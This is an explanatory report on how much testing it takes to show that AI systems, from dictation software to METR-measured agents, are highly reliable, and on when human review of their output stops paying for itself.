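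The objection may become stronger as developers collect more varied recordings, and the newest system in Metzger's comparison is already a year old. More varied data would also make the case mix less important by narrowing the gap between easy and hard recordings. But it can't solve concept shift, because someone would still have to tell a program trained on every accent whether the hospital writes "color" or "colour".

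## How much testing it takes to show a low error rate

Suppose a hospital will let its dictation software file notes without review once fewer than 1 note in 10,000 contains a serious error. Even if the software already meets that standard, the hospital needs a very large test to confirm it.

### The rule of three

If each note has an independent chance p of containing a serious error, the chance that n notes in a row contain none is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has seen a clean record looks for the largest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time:

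(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

An evaluator who sees no failures in n independent cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and it has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

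A failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to show a given error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing at most one failure in n independent trials is about e^(−np)(1 + np), which equals 5% when np is 4.74.

| Failures seen in n cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cases needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
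| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The evaluator has to choose the size of the test in advance. An evaluator who stops at 30,000 cases if there are no failures, but continues to 47,000 if there is one, will pass software with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%, because the software gets a second chance to pass.

Software that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. For a 90% chance, its true error rate must be about 1 in 285,000.

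Small tests provide very little information about how often rare errors occur. Zolkepli's best version of Whisper produced words for one of 42 silent clips, or 2.4%, but the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is about 11%.

### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

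| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

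The second row has far more miles because it is for estimating the death rate, which takes more data than putting an upper bound on it. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so getting the margin down to 20% requires data on 96 deaths. The third row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the larger estimates for using a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The estimate of 275 million miles doesn't use this approximation, and the estimates in the second and third rows assume nearly 100 failures each, enough for it to work well. The approximation is less reliable for larger improvements over human drivers, because fewer deaths would be expected during the test. If the true fatality rate were 50% lower than the human one, the formula behind the third row would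 give about 1.1 billion miles, with only about six expected deaths.

Aircraft software must meet much stricter standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

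The two NASA researchers also examined ways around this, such as fixing bugs during the test and extrapolating the improvement. As programmers removed the second to sixth bugs from one experimental program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Even a long test can miss such joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000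 hours, and two of the three fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Testing faster than real time helps systems that receive few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. However, Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. For dictation, this checking is most of the work. At ten minutes a note, checking 30,000 notes takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A large hospital group could afford this, so the argument against testing is much weaker for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 than for one in a billion. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing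 Software Reliability* that evaluators can justify relatively modest claims scientifically, but not stronger ones.

### What breaks the calculation

Lorenzo Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that it assumes no change in the car or in how people use it (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, mailing list post). The rule of three also requires that the cases be independent and that the evaluator notice every failure.

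Test cases are often too similar to be independent. Suppose the 30,000 notes come from 100 doctors who dictated 300 each. In the extreme case, the software gets either all of a doctor's notes right or all of them wrong, so the test contains only 100 independent cases and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.01%. For real notes, the bound lies somewhere between these two figures.

Clustering can also create a false trend. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions from 2017 to 2019 when self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what it would be if failures were independent, which widens the margin of error by about 40%. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but with the wider margin the fall was indistinguishable from chance.

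Changes to the software make old results less useful. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a new model, prompt or tool might affect. A company that checks 1,000 cases a month and replaces its model every month never has more than 1,000 cases for the current version. Even if it finds no errors, the upper bound on the system's error rate stays at 0.3%, however many years it keeps testing. The same problem arises when a company repairs a fault and continues the test, because the earlier cases came from a different program.

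*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people reviewing medical trials with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. People checking an AI system's output can miss failures too. If they notice only a share d of failures and find none in n outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. The clinicians who checked a scribe vendor's notes without help may have noticed only about a quarter of the faulty ones. With d = 1/4, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 120,000 notes in which the checkers find no faults.

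A test can also contain the wrong mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends weighting existing test results by how often each kind of case should occur in use. This works for an observed error rate, but a test with no errors leaves nothing to weight, so the evaluator has to recalculate the upper bound on the error rate. If hard recordings are 20% of use but only 600 of the 30,000 test cases, their failure rate could be as high as 3/600, or 0.5%. The overall rate could be 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.1%, ten times the limit the hospital wanted to show. If a kind of case is missing from the test, the test gives no upper bound on its failure rate.

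### Why nobody has measured a 99% time horizon

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. A single test case can take a human expert several hours, so testing an agent on 30,000 cases is not feasible. METR, an organisation that tests agents, summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the agent completes it with a stated probability. METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%.

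METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why it gives no time horizon for a 99% success rate. METR would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which would make it harder to design them and to measure how long people take. Broken tasks and the choice of method would also affect the result much more. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to its horizons at lower success rates, but that is an inference from those rates.

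In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon paper, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. This agrees with the rule of three, since 3/300 is 1%. If each band covered a doubling in length, covering one second to 20 hours would take 16 bands, or about 4,800 tasks. METR has about 230 tasks, in about 80 families of similar tasks.

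Running each task more often wouldn't substitute for testing more tasks. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Six successes on the same task are therefore much weaker evidence of a low error rate than one success on each of six different tasks.

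METR could calculate a 99% horizon from the curve it already fits, but the answer would depend on a handful of failures. In a March analysis, METR (2026) counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This raised the 80% horizon from just over one hour to just over two, but lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Extending the original curve to 99% gives a horizon of roughly 15 seconds, while extending the altered curve gives roughly four minutes.

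Kwa also says that the share of faulty tasks must be far below 1%. Suppose an automatic check rejects every solution, even correct ones, on 2% of the tasks in each length band. A perfect agent then scores 98% at every length. Because no agent can reach 99%, even on the shortest tasks, every agent's measured 99% horizon is zero.

| Measured success rate | True success rate needed if 2% of tasks are broken | If 0.5% are broken | If 0.1% are broken |
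|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| 80% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99.5% | 99.1% |

Broken tasks hardly matter when measuring success rates of 50% or 80%. At 99%, if even 0.5% of tasks are broken, an agent can make only half as many real errors as the threshold implies. Higher success rates still matter in practice. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

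For dangerous tasks, evaluators instead want to show that an agent almost never succeeds. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps, each of which an agent has tried ten times without success. At 97.5% confidence, its chance of success could still be as high as about 8.8% per step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress after a failure, that chance stays below 1% for only ten attempts. These limits assume that the agent does no better in use than in the test.

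### What other evidence can add

Evaluators can weight failures by severity, so that a trivial slip doesn't count as much as a deleted database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent's rule violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, then multiplies the average weight by the share of tasks with a violation. But an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the same risk score, 0.01, as one with severe violations in 1%. The paper therefore leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. Weighting also doesn't make the test smaller. A hospital that cares only about serious errors still needs 30,000 notes without one.

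Simulation can reduce the number of test cases needed if the evaluator knows where failures occur. Suppose all serious errors happen in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 consultations. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000, the software has to fail in less than 10% of those situations, and 30 simulations without a failure are enough to show that. This saving depends on the assumption that no serious errors happen elsewhere. The simulations must also be realistic. In PureDocBench, the simulated page damage was much milder than real damage. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) treats finding failures early and estimating a success rate as separate goals, and a test designed to find failures doesn't directly measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

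Language models offer another shortcut, because an evaluator can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each question even if the model doesn't give one during the test. These estimates distinguish near misses from safe answers, which the rule of three treats alike. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these probabilities to predict risks in deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) made reliable predictions for unseen questions, though its 7,725 questions were paraphrases of only 309. The 2025 paper did not study changes in the kinds of questions people ask, and suggests building tests from past use or a small trial release.

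Kalra and Paddock also recommend pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. A staged release tests the software on real inputs while limiting the harm. After n clean cases, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so the next n cases should produce no more than about three failures on average. A hospital that starts with 300 clean cases and doubles the total at each stage passes 30,000 after seven stages. Going straight from 300 to 3,000 would risk about 27 failures. People still have to check every output during these stages, or the hospital won't know whether the record is clean.

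Monitoring a deployed system can detect changes that no earlier test could have covered. But if reviewers check a random 1% of notes, about 100 errors occur for each one they find. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1 in 1,000 at a hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day. Reviewers who read ten notes a day will need 100 days on average to find the first error, even if they never overlook one.

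For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend a separate control that checks each action before it takes effect and that the agent can't switch off. Such a control can prevent harm as well as record it. But the control and the agent may fail on the same cases, especially if both use the same model, so an evaluator can't just multiply their failure rates. If each fails in 1% of cases, the rate at which both fail could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, and only testing them together can narrow that range.

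## Forecasting high reliability from past trends

Nobody has measured a 99% time horizon, so forecasters have to extend METR's trends for 50% and 80% success to estimate when AI agents will be 99% reliable. To do this, they have to assume how success falls as tasks get longer, and assumptions that fit the same data equally well can give very different dates.

### How METR fits the curve

METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled contractors on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the length of the task. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

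p(d) = 1 / (1 + (d/H)^k)

Here p(d) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time d. H is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when d equals H. The exponent k sets how steeply success falls with task length. Solving for other success rates gives

80% horizon = H × (1/4)^(1/k)

99% horizon = H × (1/99)^(1/k)

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Six months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

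The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best agents fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the new collection as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

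The growth rate is better established than the individual horizons. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error of that size would move a forecast by about five months.

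### Whether higher success rates follow the same trend

METR bases its expectation for the 99% horizon on how similar the 50% and 80% trends have been. If k stays the same, each horizon is a fixed multiple of H, so all the horizons grow at the same rate.

Recent models give some reason for doubt. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, but the 80% horizon grew only about two and a half times. Some commenters on *METR Time Horizons* point out that the 80% horizon seems to have returned to its older, slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. Others suspect that noise has inflated the latest 50% estimates.

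A small change in k greatly changes the 99% horizon. GPT-5's two horizons imply a k of about 0.81 and a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon five times as long as GPT-5's, but its implied 99% horizon is only 15 seconds, about half of GPT-5's. If its failures on tasks under 15 minutes are counted as successes, its implied 99% horizon is four minutes, eight times GPT-5's. Whether the 99% horizon appears to have shrunk or grown between the two models therefore depends on how those failures are counted. METR also tested the two models on slightly different sets of tasks.

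METR suggests in its March analysis that its published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though it can't rule out any increase from zero to 50%. That would narrow the gap between the trends but not close it.

### Three curves through the same two points

Suppose an agent had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours in May 2026. At least three curves pass through both points.

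The first assumes a constant risk of failure. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. A long task is then like a long chain of small steps, any of which can go wrong. Success falls by half for every 16 hours of task length:

p(d) = 2^(−d/16), with d in hours

Setting p to 0.99 gives d = 16 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 2, or about 14 minutes.

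The second curve, METR's logistic, passes through the same two points when k = 1.22 and gives a 99% horizon of about 22 minutes.

The third is a logistic curve for an agent that also fails 2% of tasks regardless of their length, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous or incomplete. The agent's success rate never exceeds 98%, so it has no 99% horizon.

| Task length | Constant risk | Logistic | Logistic, with 2% failing at any length |
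|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 99.98% | 98.0% |
| 14 minutes | 99.0% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| 5.2 hours | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 16% | 15% |

These curves would be hard to tell apart by testing. At one hour, the constant-risk and logistic curves differ by one percentage point, so an evaluator would need roughly 1,500 different one-hour tasks for the difference to be twice the standard error. The curves differ more at 64 hours, but METR's notice covers everything above 16 hours.

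If every horizon doubles every four months, going from 14 minutes to eight hours takes 5.1 doublings, or 20 months. Going from 22 minutes takes 4.4 doublings, or 18 months. The table uses this rate to give the month in which the agent's successors would complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time.

| Doubling time | Constant risk | Logistic | Logistic, with 2% failing at any length |
|---|---|---|---|
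| 3 months | August 2027 | June 2027 | No date |
| 4 months | January 2028 | October 2027 | No date |
| 7 months | May 2029 | December 2028 | No date |

Choosing between constant risk and the logistic curve changes the forecast date by only two to five months. The doubling time matters more, and the 2% failure rate on short tasks matters most. If that rate never falls, an agent with a 50% horizon of a thousand years will still fail one short task in 50.

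If the 2% failure rate does fall, the date when agents reach 99% reliability can depend mainly on how fast it falls. Suppose the other failures follow Ord's constant risk, with horizons doubling every four months. If the 2% halves every year, the agent's successors reach 99% on eight-hour tasks in May 2028, four months later than if it were zero. If it halves every three years, they reach 99% in July 2029. By then, nearly all the remaining failures are unrelated to task length, so faster growth in horizons would hardly bring the date forward. Trends in time horizons don't show how quickly these failures decline, because an agent that fails 2% of all tasks has almost the same 50% and 80% horizons as one without these failures.

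Without such failures, each additional nine of reliability takes about the same time. Under constant risk, cutting the failure rate on eight-hour tasks tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months, a steady pace like Karpathy's "march of nines". Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability would take another 27 months.

### How well real agents fit the example

The example assumes constant risk, under which the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. It was 5.5 times as long for GPT-5 and about 11 times as long for Claude Opus 4.6, so these agents failed more often on short tasks than the example would predict from their 50% horizons.

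Differences between tasks could explain this even if Ord is right about each task. When tasks of the same length carry different risks, as they did for GPT-5, hard tasks cause failures even at short lengths, and easy tasks keep the success rate up at long lengths. This makes the combined curve flatter than a single constant risk would.

A flatter curve leads to later forecast dates. If Claude Opus 4.6 has a 99% horizon of 15 seconds, reaching eight hours takes almost 11 doublings, which at four months each leads to September 2029. If its horizon is four minutes, reaching eight hours takes seven doublings, which leads to May 2028. The forecast therefore moves by 16 months depending on how METR counts failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes.

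The logistic curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose at an almost steady rate elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

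Both 99% horizons in the three-curve example fall inside the flat stretch. An agent's 99% horizon could grow quickly through the rest of that stretch with very little improvement in the agent, then grow more slowly, because four of the remaining doublings lie between 30 minutes and eight hours, where each one takes more improvement. Treating all doublings as equally hard could therefore give a good estimate for the 50% horizon, which is already above the flat stretch, but a poor one for the 99% horizon.

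### Accuracy and reliability in 15 models

A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or whether it can tell when it has failed. Rabanser and colleagues measured both, along with other aspects of reliability, in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times.

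The twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which leaves out safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The most important consistency metric compares outcomes on repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

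outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give only 0.36. Other consistency metrics compare the kinds of action the agent takes, their order and the computing resources it uses.

This metric can fall when an agent improves. If a model fails a task five times out of five and its successor succeeds three times out of five, the successor is more useful, but consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. The lack of progress in consistency may therefore be partly due to newer models sometimes succeeding at tasks their predecessors always failed.

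Low consistency rules out very high reliability. If an agent succeeds on 99% of attempts overall, its average outcome consistency must be at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or about 0.96, however the failures are spread over the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models they tested, including the newest, so none of them was close to 99% on the benchmarks used.

To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. *Calibration* is high if, for example, tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence has perfect calibration, but its discrimination is no better than chance, so its reports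 don't help anyone find the failures.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. To score predictability as a whole, the team uses the Brier score, which combines the two:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent in the example scores 0.91, which looks good even though the agent can't identify any of its failures.

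### Whether the result depends on the weights

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency and robustness each average three parts, while predictability is the Brier score alone. The Brier score therefore counts for a third of the total and outcome consistency for only a ninth. If outcome consistency rose by 0.3, a very large improvement, the overall score would rise by 0.03, whereas the same rise in the Brier score would add 0.1.

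Another two ninths of the score comes from two metrics that are already near their maximum, because most models recover well from tool errors and from changes in data formats. If outcome consistency, the Brier score and robustness to rephrased instructions each rose by 0.1 while everything else stayed the same, the overall score would rise by 0.056. An average of just those three metrics would rise by 0.1.

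More generally, the change in any weighted average lies between the smallest and largest changes among its parts. Someone who cares mostly about calibration and safety could fairly conclude that reliability has improved a lot, since recent models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, while someone focused on repeatable outcomes or on spotting failures on GAIA would see very little improvement. Rabanser and colleagues recommend choosing weights to suit the use. The small overall gain depends on how they combined the metrics, but progress in outcome consistency and in discrimination on GAIA is weak however the metrics are combined.

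The tests are also small. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, a success rate of about 80% has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, so a real improvement could easily go unnoticed. Faulty tasks had also made agents look less reliable. Almost all agents had higher predictability on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set of 50, because an agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the reference answer is wrong.

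### Results from real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, includes figures on its own researchers' use of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

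A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of less than four hours, compared with more than 16 hours for the best agents on METR's tasks. Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison for 80% horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as those Google observed. If horizons double every four months, each gap corresponds to 20 to 21 months of progress.

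The gap reflects a difference in tasks rather than poor measurement by METR. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher's work depends on earlier conversations and a familiar body of code. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A forecast for unsupervised use therefore has to start from the time horizon for the work in question, which may be far shorter than the published one.

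METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations, which METR published on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that results are weaker on tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

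Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by checking millions of answers automatically, but doing so is much harder for work that takes a person months to judge. If this explains the difference, reliability may rise quickly in work that can be checked automatically and more slowly in other work, and a single trend line would be wrong for both.

### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

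One reason to expect high reliability soon is that forecasters have underestimated AI before. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably.

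Progress may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If horizons also doubled twice as fast, the constant-risk example would reach eight hours at 99% after 10 months instead of 20. But the estimate is for a general index of capabilities, and reliability on GAIA barely improved while accuracy was rising.

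Other expectations proved too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours was plausible by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, came with a curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. A reader of tdo's post pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's was still only about an hour.

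These cases are too few to establish a general bias in either direction. They do suggest caution about using success at 50% as evidence for higher rates, because the forecast that proved too slow was for the 50% horizon and the one in *AI 2027* was for the 80% horizon. There is no comparable record for 99%, because nobody can check a forecast at that level without a measurement.

Cotra also explains why long tasks might become manageable all at once. A task that takes one person a year is usually a collection of shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to divide up and finish much larger projects. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because the people on a project also need to understand it as a whole.

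Dividing a project doesn't by itself make it more reliable. If 20 parts each have an independent 99% chance of being right, all 20 are right only 82% of the time. Ord's constant risk works the same way, with minutes instead of parts. The calculation changes if another agent can test each part and send back the faulty ones, though code is easier to test than a choice of research direction.

### Comparing agents with people at each task length

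A fixed target of 99% may be too strict, since people don't complete every eight-hour task either. Some forecasters therefore prefer a *human-relative horizon*, the length of the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as a person.

METR's contractors often failed. A logistic curve fitted to their attempts has a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, and their success rate on eight-hour tasks is under 30%. By this measure, GPT-5 was already more reliable than the contractors on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. On longer tasks the contractors did better, because their success rate fell more slowly with task length.

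The human-relative horizon is the point where the two curves cross. In METR's notation, with subscript A for the agent and P for people, this is where (d/H_A)^(k_A) equals (d/H_P)^(k_P). When k_A and k_P are nearly equal, the curves are almost parallel on a logarithmic scale, and a tiny change can move the crossing point enormously. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the crossing point is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people could do half of the 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% that the contractors' curve implies, it would drop to 36 minutes.

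The idea is sound, but the contractors are a poor standard for it. METR asked them to work quickly on unfamiliar problems and doubts that they had enough incentive to persist. Extending their curve to 99% gives a horizon of under two seconds. That can't be right for professionals doing their normal work, and it is another reason not to extend these curves so far.

The right human baseline also depends on how people organise the work. The notes in Zhou's study passed through a transcriptionist and a physician before anyone relied on them, and an employee who gets stuck on an eight-hour task can ask a colleague. An agent that matches one contractor working alone may still make more errors than the process it would replace.

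## When a system can work without human review

The success rate at which people can stop checking a system's work depends on how much a check costs, how many errors it catches and how much harm an error does. No single figure applies to every system, though 99% is a convenient target for forecasts.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a review costs R per case and catches a share r of the errors, and each error that gets through costs C. If a share e of the cases contain an error, reviewing a case prevents a loss of e × r × C on average. Review pays for itself only if this is more than R, so the error rate has to satisfy

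e > R / (rC)

The table assumes that a review catches 80% of errors and costs $2, or two minutes of work at $60 an hour. The last column gives the number of error-free cases needed to show that the system's error rate is below the threshold, calculated with the rule of three.

| Cost of an error | Error rate below which review stops paying | Clean cases needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5% | about 60 |
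| $500 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| $5,000 | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.005% | about 60,000 |

A hospital could sensibly let dictation software send appointment reminders without review while a person checks every prescription, even if the software makes errors equally often in both.

Most systems make several kinds of errors, and their expected costs have to be added up. Suppose 1% of a hospital's notes contain an error that costs $20 to sort out and 0.01% contain one that costs $50,000. The first kind costs $0.20 per note on average and the second $5. A review that costs $2 per note and catches 80% of both kinds saves $4.16 per note. Without the serious errors, it would save only $0.16. The review is worth its cost only because of the serious errors, which are a hundred times rarer, so a hospital that knows only the overall error rate can't tell whether it needs reviewers.

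The formula compares reviewed use with unreviewed use, and both may be unacceptable. If 5% of cases contain a $50,000 error, a $2 review is worthwhile, but the errors it misses still cost an average of $500 per case.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that someone can repair or compensate for the harm from any error. That is reasonable for a wrong appointment date, which somebody will probably notice and correct, but much less so for a death or for an agent deleting the only copy of a database. One way to handle such cases is to set a rule for each action instead of each system, for example by letting an agent prepare payments but not send them.

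Many copies of a system can also make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same ambient scribe, each for 100 notes a day, and an update introduces a fault that affects one note in 1,000. The scribe now produces 100 faulty notes a day, but each clinic gets only about one every ten days and may assume it is an isolated error. The average harm per note is the same as if the errors were unrelated, but they all occur in the same period, and the clinics may not be able to trace and correct them all. However, a single update can repair every copy.

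Whether dropping review saves money also depends on who is liable for errors. If an error costs $500 but the hospital pays only $50 of that and patients bear the rest, the hospital saves money by dropping review once the error rate is below 5%. If it paid the full cost, the rate would have to be below 0.5%. But a company that fears a lawsuit may keep a reviewer mainly to have someone sign off, even if the reviewer rarely finds anything.

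The share of errors that reviewers catch isn't fixed either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, describes this problem in cars with partial automation, where the driver has to watch the road while the software drives (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Drivers' attention fades because the task is monotonous, and many trust the technology too much.

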